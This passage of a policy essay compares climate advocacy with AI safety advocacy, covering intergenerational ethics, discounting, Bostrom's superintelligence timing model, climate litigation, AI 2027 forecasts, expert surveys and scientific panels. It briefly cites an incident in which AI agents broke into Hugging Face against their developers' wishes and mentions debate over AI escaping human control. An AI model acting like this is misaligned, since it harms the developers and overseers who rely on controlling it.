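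Edith Brown Weiss, an international lawyer, turned the idea into legal duties in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). She argued that each generation holds the planet in trust and must preserve its range of options, its quality and access to it for later generations. The duty to preserve options fits AI well, because later generations would inherit a world they couldn't change if people lost control of AI systems or a small group used them to make its own rule permanent. The duty to preserve quality is harder to apply, since AI might also leave later people much healthier and richer.

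### The non-identity problem

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit identified a problem with the second premise. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so we would not exist if our parents had conceived a month later. A large change in energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, none of the people alive would have existed without the change.

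Suppose a government burns coal freely, and the people of 2200 have hard lives that are still worth living. If the government had cut emissions, those people would never have existed. The coal did not make them worse off than they would have been, so it is hard to say that it harmed them.

Few philosophers conclude that pollution is therefore harmless. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Others hold that people have a right to clean air even if they owe their existence to the policy that polluted it. Brown Weiss assigned the rights to generations as groups, regardless of who their members are. These replies all support a duty to cut emissions, but Parfit's gives up the idea that someone has been wronged, which campaigners rely on when they speak of justice.

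AI safety advocates who expect a catastrophe soon can mostly ignore the non-identity problem. If a disaster killed everyone in 2036, most of the victims would be people alive today, and they would plainly be worse off. The problem still applies to slower dangers. If AI weakened institutions over a century, the people living with the result would owe their existence to the same history that weakened those institutions, as is also the case with climate change.

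### If later people never exist

Extinction is a problem for the first premise. In most climate scenarios, many people inherit the damage, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to have unmet needs. Read literally, Brundtland's definition does not rule out extinction, because it assumes that later generations will exist.

Jonas denied that possible people have a right to be born, but he thought people alive now have a duty to make sure humanity continues, and he put that duty before all others. Someone who already shares this conviction can object to extinction without identifying a future person it would wrong, but the conviction gives a sceptic little reason to agree. Other people argue that extinction would waste everything earlier generations built and handed on. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend on preventing extinction.

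Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit saw a far greater one between the two wars, because only extinction would prevent all the lives that could have followed. Agreeing with him about the size of that difference probably requires counting it as a loss when happy people never come into existence. Many people don't, and would not say that a couple who decide against having children have deprived anyone.

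### How much is a distant loss worth today?

Economists compare losses at different dates by discounting them. A loss of L t years from now has a present value of L / (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate.

| Annual rate | $1 trillion lost in 10 years | $1 trillion lost in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $870 billion | $249 billion |
| 5% | $614 billion | $7.6 billion |

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a discount rate of about 1.4% and called for immediate, deep emissions cuts. The economist William Nordhaus preferred rates closer to 5% and a slower start. Stern's rate gives damage a century away about 33 times as much weight as a 5% rate does, but damage ten years away only 1.4 times as much. People who expect an AI catastrophe within a decade can therefore disagree about discounting and still agree that the deaths would matter enormously.

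The discount rate matters again once we count the losses that follow the catastrophe, because extinction is permanent. If the annual loss is the same forever, its present value is 1/r times that amount, where r is the discount rate. That is about 71 years' worth of losses at 1.4% and 20 years' worth at 5%. At 5%, more than 99% of the total falls within the first century, so that rate gives almost no weight to people who would live after 2126, however soon the catastrophe comes.

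A discount rate designed for money may not apply to whether people exist. Economists usually build the rate from two parts, r = δ + ηg. The first, δ, is pure time preference, which means caring less about something just because it comes later. The second, ηg, reflects the expectation that later people will be richer and so will need an extra dollar less, which is a reason to discount their dollars but not their lives.

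Stern thought it was unfair to give people's welfare less weight just because they live later, so he set the pure time discount rate (δ) at only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity would go extinct. At 0.1% a year, that chance adds up to about 9.5% over a century. If we discount only at this rate, a loss that recurs every year forever counts as much as 1,000 times one year's loss, and at a rate of zero the total has no upper limit. Stern treated extinction risk as a reason to give the future slightly less weight, while an AI safety advocate would want governments to reduce that risk.

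### The case for talking about people alive now

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. In its best-known calculation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying humanity's spread into space by more than 10 million years. This is because humanity could last for billions of years, and one hundredth of that time is more than 10 million years.

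Shulman and Thornley, who sympathise with longtermism, argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that governments should not rely on the argument from future generations, for two reasons. Many voters reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if later generations never existed. The argument would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, and it would lose the next election.

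They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, counting only deaths. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people and, using published estimates, put the chance that AI, nuclear war or engineered pandemics will cause one in the next decade at about 1.85%. On that estimate, an average American would have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

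Suppose a package of precautions lowers the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting the benefit for ten years at 7%, the highest rate in official guidance, leaves $646 billion, which is still more than the package's cost of less than $400 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if only these people were counted.

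The short timescale matters a lot here. If the same benefit came in 100 years, a 7% discount rate would reduce its present value to about $1.5 billion.

The weakest number is the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley offer as a judgement and do not derive. It also covers a package in which about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion goes to preventing pandemics and up to $10 billion goes to AI safety research and governance. On the same assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which is a low bar. But this is a case for spending money on research. A long pause in AI development would cost far more, and to justify one in the same way, a government would have to count the benefits it was delaying.

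### What a delay would cost

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, and his calculation favours developing superintelligence quickly. About 170,000 of these people die every day, and a superintelligent system might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to a dangerous operation for a heart patient who will die without it.

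In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, which has probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so anyone who wants to maximize their life expectancy should accept a risk of up to 97%. If the technology adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

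In the 2026 paper, Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who might exist later, so its result doesn't show that he has reversed his 2003 position. The difference between the two results shows how much the case for delay depends on counting these people. If they count fully, almost any delay is worth a small gain in safety, but if they don't count at all, that gain has to be weighed against the tens of millions of lives that might have been saved in each year of delay.

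The 97% figure also depends on adding up years of life regardless of who gets them. Killing 97% of the population today so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would produce an average of 42 years, which is more than 40. Nearly everyone would call that monstrous. The heart patient chooses the operation, whereas most of humanity would have no say in a launch.

Averages also hide a conflict between generations. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years left should accept a 67% risk of immediate death, while a child with 70 years left should accept only 22%. Young people have more to lose from a reckless launch, and this argument for protecting them doesn't depend on the interests of people not yet born.

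A pause can be worthwhile even if we count only the living. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. On a crude count that assumes superintelligence would have saved them all, a one-year pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.25%. Bostrom's more detailed models also recommend waiting when the initial risk is high and researchers are making steady progress on safety, though usually for less than ten years. A 3% discount rate generally lengthens the recommended wait because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life more than that of the next few decades. Discounting therefore tends to support delaying the technology, whereas in climate policy it usually supports delaying action.

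The dispute is largely about whether a pause would make AI safer. Bostrom suggests developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58 and writes about his own chances of reaching 65, is among the people Bostrom is counting.

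A pause would deny medical benefits mainly to people who are alive while it lasts, and later generations would get both the technology and the extra safety. A permanent ban would deny the technology's benefits to every later generation as well, which is hard to reconcile with Brown Weiss's duty to preserve options. Advocates of a ban can answer that a later parliament could repeal it, whereas extinction is irreversible. But if they appeal to the interests of future people, they also have to count the benefits those people would lose.

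### What climate claimants have won

Courts have dealt with appeals to future generations mostly by protecting people who are already alive. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had failed to protect the members of an association of older Swiss women from climate change. The judges said that states' legal obligations extend to people now living, but treated the growing burden on later generations, who cannot take part in today's decisions, as an added reason for courts to check what governments do. They thus gave legal weight to the third premise of the environmental argument without making the first an enforceable right.

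Young claimants did worse on the same day. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, the judges refused to hear a complaint by young people from Portugal against 33 countries. The claimants had not tried the Portuguese courts first, and the judges found no basis for holding the other 32 countries responsible for people outside their borders.

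Young people have won climate cases elsewhere. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left so much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030 that it threatened the future freedom of young people already alive. In *Held v. Montana*, which went to trial in 2023, young residents relied on the explicit right to "a clean and healthful environment" in Montana's constitution. They got the courts to strike down a state law that stopped regulators from considering the climate when reviewing fossil fuel projects. Future of Good's *Federal court rejects Ottawa’s bid to quash youth-led climate case* (2026) reports that Canada's federal government failed to have a youth case thrown out, so the claimants will get a full hearing on whether the government weakened its climate plan for 2030.

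The American federal courts have been much less receptive. In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 22 young people challenged three executive orders promoting fossil fuels. A judge "reluctantly" dismissed the case (Drew, 2026, *Federal Court Dismisses Youth Climate Lawsuit Challenging Trump Executive Orders*). The appeal court upheld the dismissal in June 2026 and later refused a rehearing. The appeal judges found that the injuries were too speculative to trace to the orders and that the remedy was beyond the court's constitutional powers (Law360, 2026, *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit*).

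The judges had objected that they would have to supervise hundreds of government actions. So on 16 November the lead plaintiff and 20 others, aged 1 to 27, filed a much narrower case (Drugmand, 2026, *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump’s EPA*). It challenges only the repeal of most of a 2024 rule limiting carbon emissions from power plants.

The International Court of Justice made the broadest statement on 23 July 2025, after a campaign that law students from the Pacific islands had begun six years earlier. One question before the court was what states owe to people of "present and future generations" harmed by climate change (United Nations, 2025). *What the ICJ’s historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (Winzer and Adolph, 2025) summarises the court's answer as a duty to prevent foreseeable climate harm, including by regulating private companies.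 The judges called climate change an "existential problem of planetary proportions" (*Climate justice*, 2025), but their opinion is not legally binding.

Future generations had a modest legal role even in the International Court of Justice (ICJ) opinion on climate change. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* lists fairness between generations among the principles that guide how lawyers read the climate treaties. This principle helps interpret promises governments have already made, but they have made no comparable treaty promise to limit the risk of extinction from AI.

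### What would an AI claimant have to show?

The closest precedent for an extinction claim is a lawsuit by a man named Wagner to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it could destroy the Earth. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces the ruling. Wagner had to show that he had suffered an injury or faced a credible threat of one, that the defendant's conduct was the cause, and that the court could likely remedy it. The judges found only a "speculative fear of future harm".

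An AI claimant would have better evidence than Wagner did, but would still lack much of what climate claimants can supply.

| What courts ask for | Climate claimant | AI claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the danger | IPCC findings that governments accept | Disputed forecasts, test results and some incidents |
| A personal stake | Illness in heatwaves, smoke, flood damage | For extinction, the same risk as everyone else |
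| A link to the defendant | One country's share of global emissions | A named developer and a particular model |
| A remedy judges can order | Enforce a climate law or set a national target | Stop or restrict training, usually with no statute to enforce |

Proof is the greatest obstacle. None of the governments involved in the Swiss case disputed the IPCC's findings, so the judges could treat the danger as established. For future harm, they normally require "reasonable and convincing evidence" and reject "mere suspicion or conjecture". A defendant could use the wide spread of expert estimates to contest the danger. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that AI agents can act against their developers' wishes, and the company could probably show that it suffered an injury, but this falls far short of proving that another model is likely to kill a particular claimant.

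The breadth of the harm would also make it hard for individuals to sue. The European Court of Human Rights does not let people sue on behalf of the general public, so the four women who joined the Swiss association's case as individuals had to show that climate change exposed them unusually severely, and they failed. Extinction would affect everyone equally, so nobody would be unusually exposed. An association might do better. The court let the Swiss one proceed, partly because collective action may be the only way to give a voice to people whom today's decisions leave out. *The ECtHR’s Take on Victim Status and its Recent Climate Change Cases* (Kınık, 2025) reports that the court took the same approach in a Norwegian case in October 2025, accepting Greenpeace Nordic and rejecting the individuals, although Norway won on the substance. But the court designed this rule for climate change and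 might not extend it to AI.

Claimants in an AI case could find causation easier to prove than climate claimants do. The European Court of Human Rights contrasted climate change, which has countless sources, with ordinary pollution cases, in which claimants can point to a particular factory. A company training a particular model looks more like the factory. European judges also relax the burden of proof where only the government holds the relevant information, and claimants could argue for similar treatment of developers, who know most about their own systems. Even so, AI claimants would probably have the best chance of winning if they did what the American climate claimants have now done and challenged a single decision under an existing law, though advocates would first need more laws that allow such challenges.

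### A UN promise that leaves AI out

In September 2024, governments adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations*. They promised to safeguard the "needs and interests" of later people, which is weaker than recognising their rights. The declaration defines future generations as those who do not yet exist "and who will inherit this planet". Like Brundtland, it assumes that humanity will survive.

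The UN Declaration on Future Generations does not mention AI by name. In one of its 13 commitments, governments promised to use the benefits of new and emerging technologies and reduce the risks. Other commitments cover migration, education and gender equality. Governments also promised stronger analysis of future risks, which AI safety advocates can quote when they ask for testing. But they only took "note" of a proposal for a special envoy to speak for future generations, and they put off a review until the General Assembly session that begins in 2028, which is too late for anyone who expects superintelligence before then.

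At the same summit, governments dealt with AI in a separate agreement, the Global Digital Compact. In *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo try to connect the two. The connection makes sense, but policy analysts had to draw it, which suggests that diplomats were thinking of future generations and AI as separate subjects.

### Young people as campaigners

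Climate strikers could say that older people were harming their future, and young AI campaigners can make a similar claim. The most successful group is Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in July 2020 at age 15. Under its earlier name, Encode Justice, it had members in 30 countries and in 2024 published 22 goals for governments to meet by 2030. The South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030* reports that Yoshua Bengio and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang signed them.

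Encode has since moved away from the student model. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Revanur said it began as a network of unpaid students and struggled to turn their energy into results. It now brings together groups that already have a stake in AI policy, including conservatives worried about family life, actors who fear voice cloning and mothers whose children died after using AI companions. Encode co-sponsored California's failed SB 1047 and campaigned for its successor, SB 53, and for New York's RAISE Act, another law on the most advanced models.

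Those wins don't prove that the coalition worked better than a youth movement would have. SB 53 also required much less than SB 1047. But it is telling that the organisation best placed to speak for the next generation chose to recruit people with present grievances.

Appeals to today's children keep some of the moral force of the older argument. A ten-year-old today would be 84 in 2100, so she has a stake in the rest of the century. Because she already exists and can be harmed in the ordinary sense, neither Parfit's problem nor the dispute about possible people applies to her. The approach also has some experimental support. Writing a letter to a future reader has raised support for climate policy, and messages about children do well in tests of AI appeals. But the public may hear "protect children" as a demand for safer chatbots, which lawmakers could meet in full without addressing the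 race to superintelligence.

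## Do emergencies, deadlines and scientific consensus transfer to AI?

By 2019 climate campaigners had added three claims to their moral arguments: climate change was an emergency, governments had about 12 years to act, and scientists agreed. AI safety advocates now make versions of all three, with nearer deadlines and less scientific agreement.

### How 1.5°C became a deadline

In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not say how much warming was dangerous. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace how this promise led to a deadline. From the mid-1990s policymakers increasingly treated 2°C as the limit, and the Paris Agreement added 1.5°C in 2015. Scientists then restated the temperature limit as a carbon budget. The last step was to calculate how long emissions could continue at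 the current rate before warming passed the limit.

In October 2018 the IPCC estimated that, at the current rate of warming, the world would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, which was then 12 to 34 years away. Headline writers, Greta Thunberg and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez repeated only the 12-year figure. Even Grist, in an article that questions the cliff-edge framing, drops the range and writes that the IPCC expected the world to pass 1.5°C in 2030.

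The slogan also changed what the date meant. The IPCC had estimated when warming would pass 1.5°C, while campaigners spoke of when it would be too late to avert catastrophe. The year 2030 did matter for policy, because the IPCC also found that emissions had to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by then to keep warming near 1.5°C. Missing that target would make the limit much harder to keep, but governments could still prevent a great deal of damage.

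The geographer Mike Hulme, one of Asayama's co-authors, told Grist that no cliff edge appears in any of the scientific analyses. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2024) defends the 1.5°C limit but describes it as political, though informed by science. He notes that small island states championed it first and that even 1.5°C of warming is dangerous. On this account it resembles a speed limit, which politicians set using accident statistics and which nobody thinks marks the point where driving suddenly becomes disastrous.

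When 2024 came in above 1.5°C, scientists had to explain that the Paris limit refers to a long-term average, so one hot year did not break it. Some activists concluded that the limit was already lost, as the image of 1.5°C as a cliff edge had suggested. Two of them sprayed "1.5 is dead" over Charles Darwin's grave in Westminster Abbey, according to RNZ's *Beyond 1.5* (2025). Others switched to saying that every fraction of a degree matters, which *Notes from the other existential risk* describes as a hasty rebuilding of the message. The new slogan is closer to the science, but it gives campaigners no deadline.

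Asayama and colleagues predicted in 2019 that policymakers facing a missed deadline would be tempted to extend it, for instance by counting a temporary overshoot as success if temperatures later came back down. Scientists now speak of an "overshoot" era, but IIASA's *Climate enters overshoot era and science and policy need to react* quotes researchers who want governments held to account for passing the 1.5°C limit. They point out that the International Court of Justice reaffirmed 1.5°C in 2025 as the primary agreed target, so the limit still has a legal use even though it failed as a deadline.

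### What failed forecasts cost

Asayama and colleagues also warn that a deadline could provoke "cry-wolf responses" and undermine climate science when the expected disaster doesn't arrive. Their argument is plausible, but they cite no measurement of lost trust.

Critics' favourite example is *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed millions, far fewer than he forecast, and the world's population has since more than doubled. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon.

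The forecast was plainly wrong, but how much it harmed environmentalism is much less clear. Congress passed the main American laws on clean air, clean water and endangered species in the five years after the book appeared. Opponents still quote the forecast more than half a century later, so it has certainly been useful to them, but we don't know whether it turned anyone against environmentalism who would otherwise have supported it. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's trust before and after a deadline passes, and compare those who had heard the slogan with those who hadn't. They could still do this for the 12-year deadline, which runs out in 2030.

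A warning can also look false because people acted on it. *Notes from the other existential risk* gives China's clean-energy boom much of the credit for scientists dropping some of their worst warming scenarios. Politicians can present the same change as proof that the warnings were exaggerated. In May 2026 Carbon Brief published a factcheck of President Trump's false claims about the IPCC and RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario. Ehrlich can't use this defense as easily, because farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the high-yield wheat that helped prevent famine when he warned of it.

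### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known AI deadline comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario describing how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence within about two years. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

*AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts, not the year by which this was more likely than not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and the rest to later years. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030 (the median). This forecaster sees an 80% chance that 2027 will end without the event. The table gives the medians of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's authors,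 from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (scenario published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers noticed the last of these changes. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, which looked like a delay of about seven years. The authors replied that such stories had compared the year they had previously thought most likely with the output of a new model run on Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The journalists were mistaken, but the authors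 had put 2027 in the title and, as they admit, had not reported their medians very prominently.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the revision to argue that American policy rested on a fantasy. He reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was annoyed too. Marcus was right that the future was very unlikely to match the scenario in detail, but that is true of any detailed scenario. He then declared that human-level AI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". That forecast, which runs until January 2029, is more confident than the one he was criticising.

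The forecast changed direction within months. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own scenario and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of its pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70 to 90%.

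On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 after all. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, mostly because of AI. Even in their most aggressive model, an effect that large had less than a 4% chance. Because the forecast moved this far mainly on one estimate about one company, it could move back just as quickly.

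Marcus's phrase "officially postponed" therefore looks less accurate now than it did at the time, though the scenario hasn't come true. The revisions also didn't end Kokotajlo's access to politicians. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to AI Futures Project.

### Is AI an emergency?

Other forecasters have been more sceptical of such early dates. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research put the chance at around 6% in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* In November, however, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts now thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as the following year.

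Shorter-term predictions have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast mostly accurate on tests related to AI research, while Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that models improved faster than most of its forecasting panel expected. Predictions also shift with mood. Wiblin (2026) describes expected dates moving much closer in early 2025, then further away than before in the second half of the year. A campaign built around a specific date, such as 2027, could therefore gain or lose credibility within months.

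In *Nature* in 2019, climate scientist Timothy Lenton and colleagues defined an emergency with the formula E = p × D × τ / T, where p is the probability of the disaster, D is the damage, τ is the time people need to react and T is the time they have left. If τ is greater than T, people can no longer react in time. Lenton and colleagues feared that T was already close to zero for some climate tipping points, while reaching net-zero emissions would take at least 30 years.

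For AI, suppose governments would need three years to negotiate a halt and learn to verify it. If the dangerous system is one year away, the time needed divided by the time left (τ/T) is 3, and they are too late. If it is 24 years away, τ/T is 0.125, and they have time to gather more evidence. In this invented example, people who agree on the danger but disagree on the date could differ by a factor of 24 on its urgency.

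Advocates can avoid relying on a predicted date by working to shorten τ, the time needed to react. Governments that develop inspection methods and draft an agreement now will react faster whichever forecast is right. Advocates could also try to lengthen T, the time left to act. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and his colleagues want governments to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. This deadline is a target rather than a forecast, so if superintelligence arrived in 2035, the plan would have failed but no prediction would have been wrong.

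The British Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency in May 2019 was not binding, although the government put a net-zero target into law the following month. Declaring an emergency can also help people with other aims. Asayama and colleagues worried that others would use emergency language to justify solar geoengineering or authoritarian rule. With AI, it is more likely to be used to justify a race. When asked about a pause, Vance wondered whether China would pause too, in an exchange reproduced in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. Anyone who believes that superintelligence is a year away and will decide who rules the world has a reason to try to build it first as well as a reason to stop everyone from building it.

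### Three scientific panels

When climate campaigners say that scientists agree, they can point to the IPCC, which governments founded in 1988 to assess published research. Hundreds of scientists write each major report, and governments approve its summary line by line. In 2021 governments accepted that it is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet, which makes it hard for a minister to dispute the finding at home.

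AI has two newer counterparts. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after Britain's AI summit in November 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess research on climate change | Assess what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to manage them | Assess opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
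| Who writes | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | About 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts serving as individuals |
| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Comment, but don't control the text | Appoint the members |
| Pace | A full assessment every six or seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly |

Like the IPCC, the AI panels don't tell governments which policies to adopt. They work faster because, unlike the IPCC, they don't need every government's consent, which can cause delays. In October 2026 countries failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the IPCC should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many of its nearly 200 members want the next major report in time for a UN summit in 2028, as AFP's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (2026) explains. The UN's AI panel estimates that the complexity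 of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months (Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026)). Even at the slower rate, it would double 12 times during a seven-year IPCC cycle. But the AI panels' faster process also means that a minister who dislikes a conclusion can truthfully say that the government never approved it.

The AI panels also agree on less. In the first full safety report, published in January 2025, the experts broadly agreed that AI systems of the time could not escape human control, but disagreed widely about whether later ones would. The UN panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, from economics to child safety. Its main warning is that policymakers need evidence but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI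 governance* (2026)). Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

An advocate can fairly quote that to show that nobody has proved AI safe, but quoting it as a finding that catastrophe is likely would be misleading.

### How far do AI researchers agree?

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). A minority of very high estimates raised the mean. On a different question in the same survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*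 (2025)).

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the survey because many questions seemed written from a doomer's perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others refused for the same reason, the results overstate the field's concern.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024, fewer than one in ten of those they invited. They asked each researcher to name their biggest worry in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with about 11% who named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. In a separate question, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in another poll.

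The two surveys hardly contradict each other, though O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Another 4% of the answers concerned alignment and control, which many safety advocates would count as part of AI safety. The researchers also answered before the advances of the past two years.

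Expertise in building AI may not be the relevant kind, either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but it's equally possible that worried people seek out the arguments. Such self-selection can be extreme. Before anyone had spoken at a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5%.

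For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. Part of the disagreement about risk is therefore about how fast AI will progress.

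Climate scientists agree on what caused the warming they have measured, but AI researchers have reached no such agreement about a future disaster. Advocates can still say that many researchers consider the danger far from negligible, since even a 5% or 1% chance of disaster is far higher than the risks people accept from aircraft. But it is false to say that scientists agree AI will probably kill us, and a journalist could easily show that. Whether messages about consensus persuade people is a separate question, which climate researchers have tested in experiments.

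### Exxon, tobacco and companies that warn about themselves

Campaigners often blame slow action on climate change on industry denial. From the late 1970s, Exxon's own scientists projected global warming accurately, while the company publicly emphasised doubt. Cigarette makers had done much the same about smoking and cancer. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US cites Exxon as a reason to distrust AI companies.

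The comparison has already reached policymakers. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, concluded from the histories of tobacco and fossil fuels that companies may know about dangers long before the public does. It recommended transparency, outside testing and whistleblower protections. SB 53 became law three months later with transparency rules and whistleblower protections. The history probably helped justify those measures, though the report also gave other arguments for them.

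The Exxon story doesn't fit what AI companies say in public. No oil executive of the 1980s publicly called petrol a threat to civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* records Altman's statement that superintelligence is probably the biggest danger to human survival, along with similar warnings from Musk and Amodei. Advocates can quote these public statements, whereas climate campaigners had to find oil companies' admissions in archives.

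But the warnings also arouse suspicion that the industry is exaggerating the danger. Marcus calls scenarios like *AI 2027* practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors pay more for a technology that seems about to transform the world. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5% of researchers named hype as their main worry, more than named existential risk. Someone who hears both that the industry is hiding the danger and that it is exaggerating it may reasonably stop listening to either claim.

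The Exxon comparison works better for specific conduct. A company can warn about superintelligence in general and still hide a bad test result, and its leaders can ask for regulation while paying to prevent it. Transformer reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backs Leading the Future, a network of political groups that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda". Journalists can check such claims against documents and donations without first settling how likely extinction is.

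### Would a disaster force governments to act?

*Notes from the other existential risk* rejects the belief, privately held by some climate campaigners, that a big enough crisis would bring action. It cites Hurricane Sandy, Pakistan's 2022 floods and this year's European heatwaves, none of which brought change in proportion to the problem. It explains this with the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs three things at once: a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones.

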